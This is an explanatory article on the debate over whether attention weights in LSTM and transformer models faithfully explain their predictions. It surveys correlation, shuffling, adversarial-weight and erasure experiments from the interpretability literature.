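# Whether attention weights explain what a transformer is doing

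## What attention weights are and what it means to explain a prediction

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to produce a prediction, such as the next word or the label "negative" for a film review. At many points in the stack, the network updates the vector at one position with information from the vectors at other positions, in proportions it computes afresh for each text. These proportions are the attention weights. Anyone who can run the model can print them and colour the words of a text by weight. People have long used such heatmaps to explain predictions, and since 2019 researchers have argued over whether this is justified.

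Part of that argument concerns the mechanism. The rest concerns the word "explain", which turns out to cover several different requests.

### One attention head

An attention head computes a set of attention weights. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design along with the transformer. The head multiplies the vector x_i at position i by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. This is roughly like a library search, where the query is the search terms, the key is the catalogue entry and the value is the book.

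To update position i, the head compares its query with the key at every source position j. The comparison is a dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way, and the result is a score:

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_k

Here d_k is the number of entries in a query. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because dot products tend to grow with the length of the vectors, and they suspected that very large scores would leave the next step with almost no gradient to learn from. That next step is the softmax function, which turns the scores into weights:

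A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

Every weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights for one reading position add up to 1. Suppose a head is updating "it" in "The cat slept because it was tired" and, for simplicity, has only three source tokens, "cat", "slept" and "because", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If we add a fourth source token that also scores 2, the weight on "cat" drops to 0.40, although nothing about "cat" has changed. Each weight is a share of a total, and the weights add up to 1 even when no source token is useful to the head.

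The head then averages the value vectors in those proportions and multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, W_O. It adds the result to the running vector at position i, which researchers call the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, fold these steps into one expression:

output at i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

Each source token contributes one term to this sum, and each term has two factors. A_ij is a single number. W_O W_V x_j is a vector, and the weight can only scale it. A heatmap displays the number and leaves out the vector. (Elhage and colleagues call the part of the head that produces the number the QK circuit and the part that produces the vector the OV circuit.)

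### Many heads in many layers

Each head produces one attention pattern, the full table of weights for a text. The original transformer ran eight heads in parallel in each set, and each head used vectors of 64 entries, reduced from 512. Six layers processed the source sentence and six generated the translation. Each generating layer had two sets of heads, so translating one sentence produces 144 attention patterns. BERT, the language model Google released in 2018, also has 144 heads.

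Heads in the same layer do not interact. Vaswani and colleagues describe the layer as concatenating the heads' results and multiplying by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to giving each head its own W_O and adding up the outputs. A feed-forward network between attention layers transforms the vector at each position separately and has no attention weights. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the vector at any point is the original token's vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into logits, the raw scores for each possible output.

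Above the first layer, the vector x_j no longer represents only the word at position j. A head in layer 5 that puts its weight on "it" may be collecting information that a head in layer 2 moved there from "cat", but the layer 5 heatmap will show the weight on "it". Information can also stay at its own position and reach the top layer through the residual stream without passing through any attention weight.

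### Attention on top of a recurrent network

The studies that opened the dispute in 2019 examined attention in a simpler, older design, the recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time and updates a running summary, its hidden state, at each step. The LSTM is a common variety, with gates that control what the state keeps and drops. Early translation systems compressed the whole source sentence into one such state, and they translated long sentences poorly. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) instead kept the state from every position and let the part of the network that writes the translation compute a new weighted average of them for each word. On English to French, with training sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8. They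 introduced the weights to improve translation, and being able to read them was a by-product.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mostly studies a classifier built on a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text forwards and backwards and produces a hidden state h_t for each word. The attention layer scores each state, softmax turns the scores into weights α_t, and the weighted average Σ_t α_t h_t goes into one final layer that outputs the prediction.

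The recurrent classifier has one attention pattern per text, with only the output layer above it, and everything that reaches the output has passed through the weights. In these respects it is far easier to interpret than a transformer. But each h_t already mixes in the words around it, so a weight on the state at "waste" is not quite a weight on the word "waste". Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, found that LSTM states tend to be highly similar from one position to the next, and when the vectors are nearly the same, it makes little difference which of them gets the weight. Jain and Wallace also built a comparison model without the LSTM, in which each state depends only on its own word, so a weight on a state is a weight on that word.

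Transformers mix words too, but they do it through the lower attention layers, so the mixing leaves a record in those layers' weights. A result about LSTM classifiers may or may not carry over to transformers, so it needs to be tested on them separately. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the literature that followed the first studies, found that researchers often based their claims on one or two tasks and on differing architectures.

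### Why the weights look like an explanation

Attention weights are appealing as explanations because each token gets one positive number, the numbers sum to 1, and the model already computes them for every prediction. The network also multiplies by these weights to make its prediction, whereas most other methods compute their scores afterward.

Bahdanau and colleagues plotted their weights as a grid, with English words along one side and French along the other. Where the French reversed the English order, as when "European Economic Area" became "zone économique européenne", the bright cells also ran in reverse order. They took the grid to show which source positions counted as more important for each French word. Translation is close to the best case for a heatmap, because a bilingual reader can check the weights against an alignment that exists independently of the model.

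*Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (Yang et al., 2016) applied the idea to judgements where no such alignment exists. Its model predicts a review's star rating using recurrent networks, with attention first over the words in each sentence and then over the sentences. One Yelp review calls the pork belly "delicious" and says that the writer doesn't even like scallops, but these were "a-m-a-z-i-n-g". The model correctly gives it five stars, and in the heatmap the two words of praise stand out while the remark about not liking scallops stays pale. Yang and colleagues wrote that attention offers "insight into which words and sentences contribute to the classification decision".

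Yang and colleagues had evidence beyond a few pictures. Across the test reviews, the weights on "good" were near the bottom of the range in one-star reviews and rose with the rating, while the weights on "bad" did the reverse. This is decent evidence that the weights respond sensibly to context. But they never removed "delicious" from the review and reran the classifier, so the inference that a highly weighted word contributed to the prediction rests on how natural it looks. The picture also doesn't show the raw word weights. Each word's colour represents its weight times the square root of its sentence's weight, so that words with high weights remain visible in sentences with low weights.

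In *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015) trained LSTMs to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their attention heatmaps linked "animal" to "camel" and "riding" to "rides". They warned that interpretations of these heatmaps "have to be taken with care", because the classifier also received the last hidden state directly and the network could get its answer from that state. In every transformer, the residual stream similarly lets information bypass attention.

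### Four questions in one

Someone who asks whether attention explains a prediction may want to know any of these:

1. Which input tokens mattered for the output?
2. What did this head move, and from where?
3. Why did the head attend there?
4. What does a person find convincing?

Jain and Wallace open with a film review that contains the phrase "what a waste of time". Their classifier scores it 0.01, where 1 would be fully positive, and puts a large weight on "waste". Asking which input tokens were "responsible" for the output, as Jain and Wallace put it, means asking whether "waste" produced that low score. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, ask the same question when they ask whether high weights on certain inputs lead the model to its prediction. The question concerns the whole network, from input words to output, but an attention weight is computed partway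 through. We can use the weight to answer it only if each position still represents its own word after the earlier layers, and the later layers use each position's content roughly in proportion to its weight.

What a head moved is a much more local question. Elhage and colleagues describe heads as moving information from one token's residual stream to another's. The weights partly answer this question by construction, since each weight is the share of the head's average taken from that position. But they show only where the information came from. What was moved depends on the value vector, so a head can put a large weight on a token and move almost nothing from it.

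If we ask why a head attended to a particular token, the attention weights become the thing that needs explaining. The answer has to come from the queries and keys, and so from whatever earlier layers wrote into the residual stream that those queries and keys read. The attention pattern alone can't provide it, because two heads can have identical patterns on a sentence for different reasons. One may always attend to the previous token, while the other attends to adjectives and the previous token happens to be one.

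Researchers can test whether people find a heatmap convincing without examining the model's internal workings. One way is to ask people directly. Bibal and colleagues describe an experiment in which Vashishth and colleagues showed judges the three highest-weighted words in each of 200 samples and asked whether those words were relevant to the prediction. The judges agreed closely with one another, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) above 0.8. Another way is to compare the weights with words that people have already marked, as *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) does with human annotations of sentence pairs.

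### Faithful and plausible

The usual names for this last distinction are "faithful" and "plausible". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a plausible explanation as one that convinces people, and a faithful one as one that accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. A heatmap that highlights "delicious" in a five-star review is plausible, because a human reader would have picked the same word. If the classifier actually relied on the full stop, a heatmap that highlighted the full stop would be faithful but implausible. The first three questions above are about faithfulness, and the fourth is only about plausibility.

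Mistaking a convincing explanation for an accurate one can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the actual basis for the prediction. A convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst thing to give the judge.

They also show why a useful explanation may not be faithful. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight was random. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want tests of faithfulness to exclude any human judgement. That seems right for the first three questions, but it would make no sense for the fourth.

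They also point out that any heatmap over the input, not only one made from attention weights, assumes that some parts matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. In "not bad", neither word has a separate contribution for a heatmap to show, so the heatmap will mislead somewhat whichever method produced it. Partly for this reason, they think every method will fail a strict yes-or-no test of faithfulness, and they ask instead how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs.

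### Other ways to measure what mattered

To check whether the weights are faithful, researchers need something to check them against. Three tools recur throughout the literature.

Gradient attribution scores an input token by how sensitive the output is to a small change in it. If a small change to the input for "waste" shifts the review's score a lot and a similar change for "movie" hardly shifts it, "waste" gets the higher attribution score. Jain and Wallace use the absolute value of the derivative of the output with respect to the token's entry in the input, holding the attention weights fixed.

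Leave-one-out scores a token by how much the output changes when the token is removed. If deleting "waste" from the review raises the probability of "positive" from 0.01 to 0.40, "waste" scores 0.39. For outputs with several classes, Jain and Wallace sum the absolute changes in all the probabilities and halve the total, which also gives 0.39 here.

Ablation means removing or overwriting part of a model or its input to see what changes. Leave-one-out is the case where that part is a single token. Researchers also ablate model components, for example by setting the output of one of BERT's 144 heads to zero and measuring how much accuracy the model loses. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes mean ablation, which instead replaces the head's output with its average over a dataset, so that later layers receive something closer to their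 normal input.

None of these measures is a gold standard. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, so it may not predict the effect of deleting a word. Leave-one-out can miss redundancy. If a review contains both "waste" and "awful" and either would be enough for the prediction, deleting one changes almost nothing, so both look unimportant. Attention heads can be redundant in the same way. Jain and Wallace say they do not treat gradients or leave-one-out as the truth about what mattered. When attention disagrees with one of these measures, either could be wrong.

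### The dispute

Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights were faithful explanations, they should agree with other measures of importance, and replacing them with different weights should change the prediction. They tested both claims on text classification, question answering and sentence-pair judgements, and titled their paper *Attention is not Explanation*. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied within months. They agreed that the question was serious, but objected to how Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights, and held that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. A large literature followed, though Bibal and colleagues complain that many of the researchers did not cite each other. Researchers still use attention to explain predictions. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), for example, cites both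 sides of the dispute and offers attention scores over the sentences of a legal case as a useful explanation. It also checks how the predictions change when the highest-scoring sentences are missing.

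## Do attention weights agree with other measures of importance?

Jain and Wallace computed attention weights, gradients and leave-one-out scores for the same test texts and measured how well the rankings from attention matched those from the other two.

### The 2019 experiment

Seven of their tasks were two-way classifications: the sentiment of single sentences from film reviews (SST) and of whole reviews (IMDB), whether a tweet reports a bad reaction to a drug, whether a newsgroup post is about hockey or baseball, whether a news article covers business or world news, and two diagnoses from hospital discharge summaries. They also used four question-answering datasets and SNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The main encoder was a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM).

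They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which takes every pair of words in a text and checks whether the two rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.37 means that the two rankings put about 68 of every 100 pairs of items in the same order, compared with 50 expected by chance.

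Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, to measure how much the output changes if a word changes slightly while its weight stays the same. This leaves out one way a word can affect the output, since changing a word also changes the weights. Leave-one-out includes this effect, because the network recomputes its weights after each deletion, and it gave similar results. The table shows average τ for eight of the datasets. Ranges cover the different classes.

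| Dataset | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, averaging encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| AG News | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
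| bAbI, task 2 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

For the BiLSTM, every average τ is below 0.5. Nearly all the IMDB correlations are statistically significant, but reviews average 179 words, which is long enough for even a weak correlation to be significant. On SST, where sentences average 19 words, τ is about the same but fewer than 60% of the correlations are significant.

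Wiegreffe and Pinter, who criticized much of the rest of the paper, called these experiments convincing but questioned two of the datasets. When they forced the BiLSTM to weight every position equally, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. Because the model hardly needs attention on these datasets, they are poor tests of whether attention explains its predictions, and the very low correlations for 20 Newsgroups should not count for much. But AG News has the same problem and its correlations are similar to those for IMDB, so this can't fully explain the weak agreement.

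*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) repeated the test on hospital records, where a misleading explanation could do harm. The models predicted readmission, death within a year, surgical complications and diagnoses from notes that averaged between about 2,600 and 3,900 tokens. Adding attention to an LSTM raised the AUC (the chance that the model ranks a positive case above a negative one) from 0.63 to 0.71 for readmission and from 0.74 to 0.83 for mortality. Agreement between attention and gradients was still weak for the BiLSTM, with τ between 0.24 and 0.49, and higher for the averaging encoder, with τ between 0.55 and 0.89. The same group used the same procedure, so the paper extends the earlier result to a new domain but isn't an independent check.

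### Why the averaging encoder agrees better

The averaging encoder is the comparison model without the LSTM, in which each state h_t depends only on word t. If the weights are fixed, the gradient score for word t is therefore

g_t ∝ α_t · |θ · ∂h_t/∂x_t|

where θ is the output layer's weight vector and ∂h_t/∂x_t is the change in the state as the word changes. The attention weight is itself a factor in the gradient, so some of the agreement is plain arithmetic. What keeps τ below 1 is the other factor, which is large for a word like "awful" and small for one like "the".

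In a BiLSTM, word t affects the states at every position, and the score becomes

g_t ∝ |Σ_s α_s θ · ∂h_s/∂x_t|

α_t multiplies only one term of the sum. "Waste" can have a large gradient because the network put its weight on a state three words later that contained information from "waste". Jain and Wallace suspected this kind of mixing. The same contrast appears with leave-one-out, where τ was on average about 0.375 higher for the averaging encoder.

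*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* describes a more direct test than comparing two encoders. Its LSTM still reads context, but the training objective penalises hidden states that all point the same way. The Pearson correlation between attention and gradients, which compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks, rose from 0.55 to 0.79 on Yelp reviews and from 0.16 to 0.70 on the second bAbI task. It rose on every dataset except SNLI, where it fell from 0.58 to 0.51. Accuracy mostly stayed close to that of the ordinary LSTM. So the mixing of context into hidden states does seem to cause a good part of the disagreement between attention and gradients. Retraining can reduce that disagreement, though the resulting heatmap explains the retrained model and not the original one.

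Depth appears to have a similar effect in transformers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) compares attention scores with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. The two agree much more closely in one-layer transformers than in deep ones, where attention scores reflect little of the structure the model has learned.

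If mixing is the problem, attention might do better when judged on the hidden states it weights. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, estimated how much the state at each attention rank reveals about the output (their mutual information). For a BiLSTM with the additive form of attention that Jain and Wallace mainly used, higher-ranked states consistently carried more information, though the ordering became unreliable where the weights were nearly equal. This is limited support for attention, because Wen and colleagues pooled the states at each rank across all the test texts, so the result describes the layer's average behaviour, not any one prediction.

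### Is rank correlation too harsh?

Kendall's τ counts every pair equally, including pairs of words that hardly matter. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) illustrates this with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." One imaginary method gives the first six words scores that rise from 0.01 to 0.06 and gives "great" 1.00. Another gives the first six words scores that fall from 0.06 to 0.01 and gives "great" 0.80. A reader would say that the methods agree. But of the 21 word pairs, the 15 that don't involve "great" are in opposite order, so τ is (6 − 15)/21, or −0.43, while the Pearson correlation is 0.99.

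Pearson correlation has the opposite weakness. The 0.99 comes entirely from "great", and the correlation would barely change if two methods disagreed about every word except one dominant one. Jukić and colleagues prefer it anyway, because small differences among unimportant words are likely to be noise.

Jain and Wallace had a good reply to this problem. Noise among unimportant words should lower every correlation, including the one between gradients and leave-one-out. Yet τ between those two was on average more than 0.2 higher than τ between attention and leave-one-out, and about 0.25 higher than τ between attention and gradients. The choice of correlation measure can change the numbers a lot, but it doesn't explain why attention agrees less with the other two. Jain and Wallace left open the possibility that attention agrees with the other measures on the top few words only. They also admitted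 that how strong a correlation "should" be is subjective.

### Newer methods and a transformer

The reply depends on the other measures agreeing with one another. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, checked whether they still do with more recent methods and a transformer. They used five methods:

- LIME masks random subsets of words and fits a simple linear model to the changes in output.
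- Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.
- DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those on a reference input.
- Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, a way of dividing a total fairly among contributors. Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients and Deep-SHAP on DeepLIFT.

They applied these to a BiLSTM and to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using 500 test examples from each of five datasets. DistilBERT has many attention patterns for each text, so they used attention rollout to combine them, which multiplies the attention matrices layer by layer. Their transformer result is therefore about rollout, not the weights of any one head.

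For the BiLSTM, the attribution methods agreed more with one another (average τ of 0.43) than with attention (0.18), the pattern Jain and Wallace had found. For DistilBERT, they agreed less with one another (0.11) than with attention (0.17). These averages leave out pairs that share an implementation, such as DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP approximate the same quantity, but their τ on SST-2, a version of the sentiment task, was only 0.04 for DistilBERT, compared with 0.81 for the BiLSTM.

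Neely and colleagues froze the attention weights to be uniform in both models. The BiLSTM's accuracy moved by less than a percentage point on every dataset, while DistilBERT's fell from 0.779 to 0.599 on MultiNLI, another task about whether one sentence follows from another. This is awkward for the whole debate, because the clean pattern in which only attention disagrees with the other measures comes from the BiLSTM, which could do nearly as well without learned attention weights.

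### What disagreement can show

Neely and colleagues conclude that rank correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar, not whether either is good, unless one of them is known to be right. If we required agreement, we would have to conclude that at most one of the five methods is near the truth on DistilBERT, and we couldn't tell which. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) adds an example from SST-2 in which nearly all the heatmaps highlight "technically" and look much alike, although the average τ is 0.01. Comparing only the top words doesn't obviously help. The paper notes that *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found widespread disagreement among methods on text, tables and images, whether the number of top features was fixed or varied.

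Jukić and colleagues accept that the correlations are low but dispute the conclusion drawn from them. They argue that a single trained model can have only one importance ranking for a given decision, so when two methods disagree, at least one is unfaithful.

Two rankings of the same inputs can differ and both be correct, because "important" has more than one meaning. Suppose a model's score is 3a + b, and for some input a is 0.1 and b is 10. A small change in a moves the score three times as much as the same change in b, so a ranks first by the effect of a small change. But b contributes 10 to the score and a contributes only 0.3, so b ranks first by contribution. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) calls the first measure sensitivity and the second saliency, and notes that plain gradients measure sensitivity while Integrated Gradients measures saliency.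 So Jukić and colleagues are right only once someone has defined "important".

This weakens Jain and Wallace's case but doesn't refute it. Gradients and leave-one-out define importance differently, yet they still largely agreed on the BiLSTM. LIME, which masks words, and Integrated Gradients, which doesn't, also largely agreed. On IMDb their τ was 0.65, while attention's τ was 0.20 with LIME and 0.22 with Integrated Gradients. When measures built on different principles agree with each other but not with attention, the most likely explanation is that attention is tracking something else. A shared bias could also make them agree, and *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) argues that attribution methods can favour particular words and positions, but the bias would have to be common to masking and gradients.

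Disagreement with other measures of importance counts against attention only where those measures agree better with each other. On SNLI, gradients agreed with leave-one-out no better than attention did. On DistilBERT, there was no consensus among the other measures. The correlations are therefore fairly good evidence that raw attention weights are poor guides to input importance in BiLSTM classifiers, but they provide almost no evidence about transformers.

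Some of the disagreement also seems to come from the models rather than the methods, because entangled representations are hard for any method that gives each word a single score. Jukić and colleagues retrained a BiLSTM and DistilBERT with one of two penalties, the first keeping hidden states distinct from each other and the second keeping each hidden state close to its own word's embedding. The penalties were meant to make attention more faithful, but they also made the attribution methods agree better with one another. On a question-classification task, the first penalty raised the average τ between methods on the BiLSTM from 0.37 to 0.77. On SST, the second raised it from 0.15 to 0.33 on DistilBERT.

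In 2022 Neely and colleagues suggested trying several methods and asking people whether the explanations match their intuition for the task. This is a step backward from the diagnostic tests they had recommended a year earlier, because intuition can show that a heatmap is plausible, but nobody doubted that heatmaps are often plausible.

### Using a method built for the purpose

Bastings and Filippova think the debate has overlooked an obvious alternative to attention weights, which is saliency methods. The studies that began the debate were meant to find which input words mattered most, implicitly for a model developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. Saliency methods are designed for that purpose. Most of them follow the whole computation from the word embeddings to the output, while an attention weight reflects only one point along the way. Ease of use doesn't justify choosing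 attention either, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. Bastings and Filippova also question why researchers who judge attention by comparing it with gradients don't use the gradients instead.

This argument is hard to rebut for a developer with that goal, but it leaves open which saliency method to use. Bastings and Filippova don't endorse one, and the DistilBERT results show that the choice can change the explanation completely. Bastings and Filippova also concede that deleting words produces texts unlike anything in the training data, and that one score per word explains a deep network only in a very narrow sense.

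In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) define a token's influence as the effect of removing it. They remove random subsets of the input, record how the probability of the model's response changes, and compute the rank correlation between these measured effects and the effects predicted from a set of scores. Neely and colleagues' objection doesn't apply here, because the measured effects are correct by definition. Attention averaged over all heads did poorly on the language model Phi-3.5-mini. In earlier work with the same lead author, it had come close to ablation-based methods for some models and failed for others.

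Averaging across heads was a large part of the problem. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the shortest field goal in a football game, one head in layer 19 put high weights on the three field-goal distances, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to seemingly unrelated words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned one coefficient per head from 2,000 training examples, with 32 ablations per example. The weighted combination predicted ablation effects on new texts about as well as methods that run many ablations for every text, and computing it on Llama-3.1-8B was more than eight times faster than a single backward pass. So attention weights contain usable information about which tokens mattered, at least when ablations are first used to find which heads to trust. This is a better reason to use them than Bastings and Filippova allowed for in 2020, but the scores' credibility still depends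 on the ablations.

They don't object to other uses of attention. They call studying its role inside a model "a perfectly justified research goal" and cite work that identified distinct functions for individual transformer heads. They also allow that attention may serve a different user well, as in a study where heatmaps from attention trained with supervision helped people finish a task faster. A saliency score for each input word doesn't show what a head moves or why it attends where it does.

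## What happens when the weights are replaced or erased

Researchers can compare attention with other importance scores without altering the model, but they can also change the attention weights and see how the output responds. If a classifier labels a review negative because its attention weight is on "waste", moving that weight to other words should change the label.

### Shuffling the weights

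Jain and Wallace started with the crudest change. For each test text, they ran the BiLSTM once, kept its hidden states fixed, and randomly shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times, then took the median change in the output. They measured the change with total variation distance (TVD), the same half-sum of absolute differences they used for leave-one-out. With two classes, TVD equals the change in the probability of either class, so a TVD of 0.01 means that the probability moved by one percentage point.

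For the "waste of time" review, which scored 0.01, reassigning the attention weights to random words changed the score by a median of 0.006. Reassigning the weights also made little difference for many other texts, including texts where a single word held a large share of the weight. A heatmap looks most like an explanation for those texts, because it highlights only one or two words.

Part of this may come from the probability scale. A classifier that is already 99% sure has little room to move. If the probability of the other class falls from 0.01 to 0.004, it changes by only 0.006, but the same change in the raw score would take an undecided prediction from 0.50 to 0.28.

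The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in a discharge summary are very reliable signs of the diagnosis, so the predicted probability drops when the weight moves off them. The averaging encoder, which doesn't mix context into its states, also responded more sensibly to changed weights.

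### Searching for the most different weights

Random shuffles show what typically happens. Jain and Wallace also searched, text by text, for "adversarial" weights, which differ as much as possible from the model's own while leaving the output almost unchanged. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(α, α′) = ½ KL(α ‖ m) + ½ KL(α′ ‖ m)

Here m is the average of the two sets, and KL(p ‖ m) = Σ_t p_t log(p_t / m_t). The JSD is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when no word has a nonzero weight in both sets. If a two-word text has weights of 0.9 and 0.1, swapping them gives a JSD of 0.37.

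The search looks for k alternatives at once:

maximise Σ_i JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α) + 1/(k(k−1)) · Σ_{i<j} JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

subject to TVD(y⁽ⁱ⁾, y) ≤ ε for every i

The objective rewards alternatives that are far from the original weights and from one another. Jain and Wallace set ε to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, where small changes across many possible answers can add up to a large TVD. In practice, they replaced the strict limit with a large penalty for exceeding it and optimized the alternative weights by gradient steps, keeping the rest of the network fixed. For each text, they reported the largest JSD among the alternatives that stayed within ε.

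For many texts, the divergence between the original and replacement weights came close to its maximum of 0.69. In the "waste" review, the search found weights that highlight "was" and still give an output of 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so explaining it by the most heavily weighted word is misleading. Such weights were only slightly harder to find for texts with one dominant weight. Positive diabetes predictions were again an exception.

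Jain and Wallace conceded two points that their critics later pressed. The trained attention layer might score the adversarial weights as very unlikely. A text may also contain several sufficient reasons for a prediction, so a second heatmap could be another correct but partial explanation.

### Erasing weights until the decision flips

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed weights instead of moving them. They used a less demanding test than Jain and Wallace, checking only whether the weights pick out the hidden states that mattered to the output layer, regardless of which words those states represent. To erase a state, they set its weight to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and ran the output layer again. Without rescaling, the weighted average would shrink towards zero, which would never have happened in training.

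Serrano and Smith's models sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted ratings for IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Some had one attention layer over all the words. Others followed the hierarchical design of Yang and colleagues, and in these Serrano and Smith erased only the attention weights on sentences.

Erasing the highest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one, and when it changed the output less, the two weights tended to be close. But even when the top weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, the two erasures often had nearly the same effect. In the hierarchical recurrent models, erasing the top sentence's weight left the decision unchanged for more than four in five documents, although these models typically weighed ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith think this is because documents repeat their evidence. For example, several sentences in a question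 about sport may each be enough to identify its topic.

They therefore erased states one after another, from the top of a ranking down, until the decision flipped. A good ranking should get there quickly. They compared four:

- descending attention weight
- random order
- the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight
- that gradient multiplied by the weight

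Attention often beat the random order, but the gradient ranking usually beat attention. Serrano and Smith tested 16 models with an encoder that mixed in context. In ten of them, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than attention for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention did.

The word-level recurrent models also often kept their decision until a large share of the states had been removed, in texts that can run to hundreds of words. Decisions flipped earlier with an encoder that mixes in only a few neighbouring words, and much earlier still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention also ranked the states about as well as the gradient did, or better. This agrees with the correlation results, where attention matched other measures best when each state represented its own word.

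A decision that flips only after many weights are erased doesn't count against attention in particular. If every state contains the evidence, no ranking can find a short list of states whose removal flips the decision. The comparison with gradients is more informative, though it slightly favours gradients, because the gradient with respect to a weight measures how much the output changes per unit of weight on that state, and the test changes those same weights. The gradient's advantage is also why the result matters, since the gradient reflects how strongly the state itself affects the output, which the weight leaves out.

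### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter had two objections to the experiments with replaced weights. The first is that attention weights are not free parameters. Training adjusts the attention layer together with the encoder and the output layer, so they come to depend on each other. Jain and Wallace cut out the attention layer and set every weight by hand, separately for each text. This shows what the output layer would do with other weights, but not that any trained model would produce them. If no model would, those weights are not a rival explanation.

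Wiegreffe and Pinter also hold that a prediction can have more than one explanation, so finding another doesn't make the one based on attention false. A two-way classifier outputs a single number, and a film review has so many words that the model can combine their states in many different ways to reach it. Wiegreffe and Pinter were therefore not surprised that a search over each text separately found some of these combinations.

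How far this second argument succeeds depends on what we want explained. Attention weights correctly record the proportions in which the model averaged its states. But if nearly any proportions would have given the same output, the weights don't explain why the output was "negative" and not "positive". In the same way, if someone drives to work along the river when the motorway would have taken the same time, their route doesn't explain why they arrived at nine. Wiegreffe and Pinter take a similar view. They see value in the idea of testing other weights when the aim is a faithful account of how inputs lead to outputs, but say that the existence of alternatives is irrelevant when the aim is only a plausible account.

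### Four tests of the weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the per-text search with four tests, using the same BiLSTM on the two-way classification tasks.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested a baseline model that must weight every position equally. Compared with learned attention, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 on Anemia, from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb and from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST. F1 barely changed on the two news datasets, so they left those out of the later tests, on the ground that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This result also partly supports Jain and Wallace, since it shows that a model can have an attention layer that produces appealing heatmaps but contributes almost nothing to the task.

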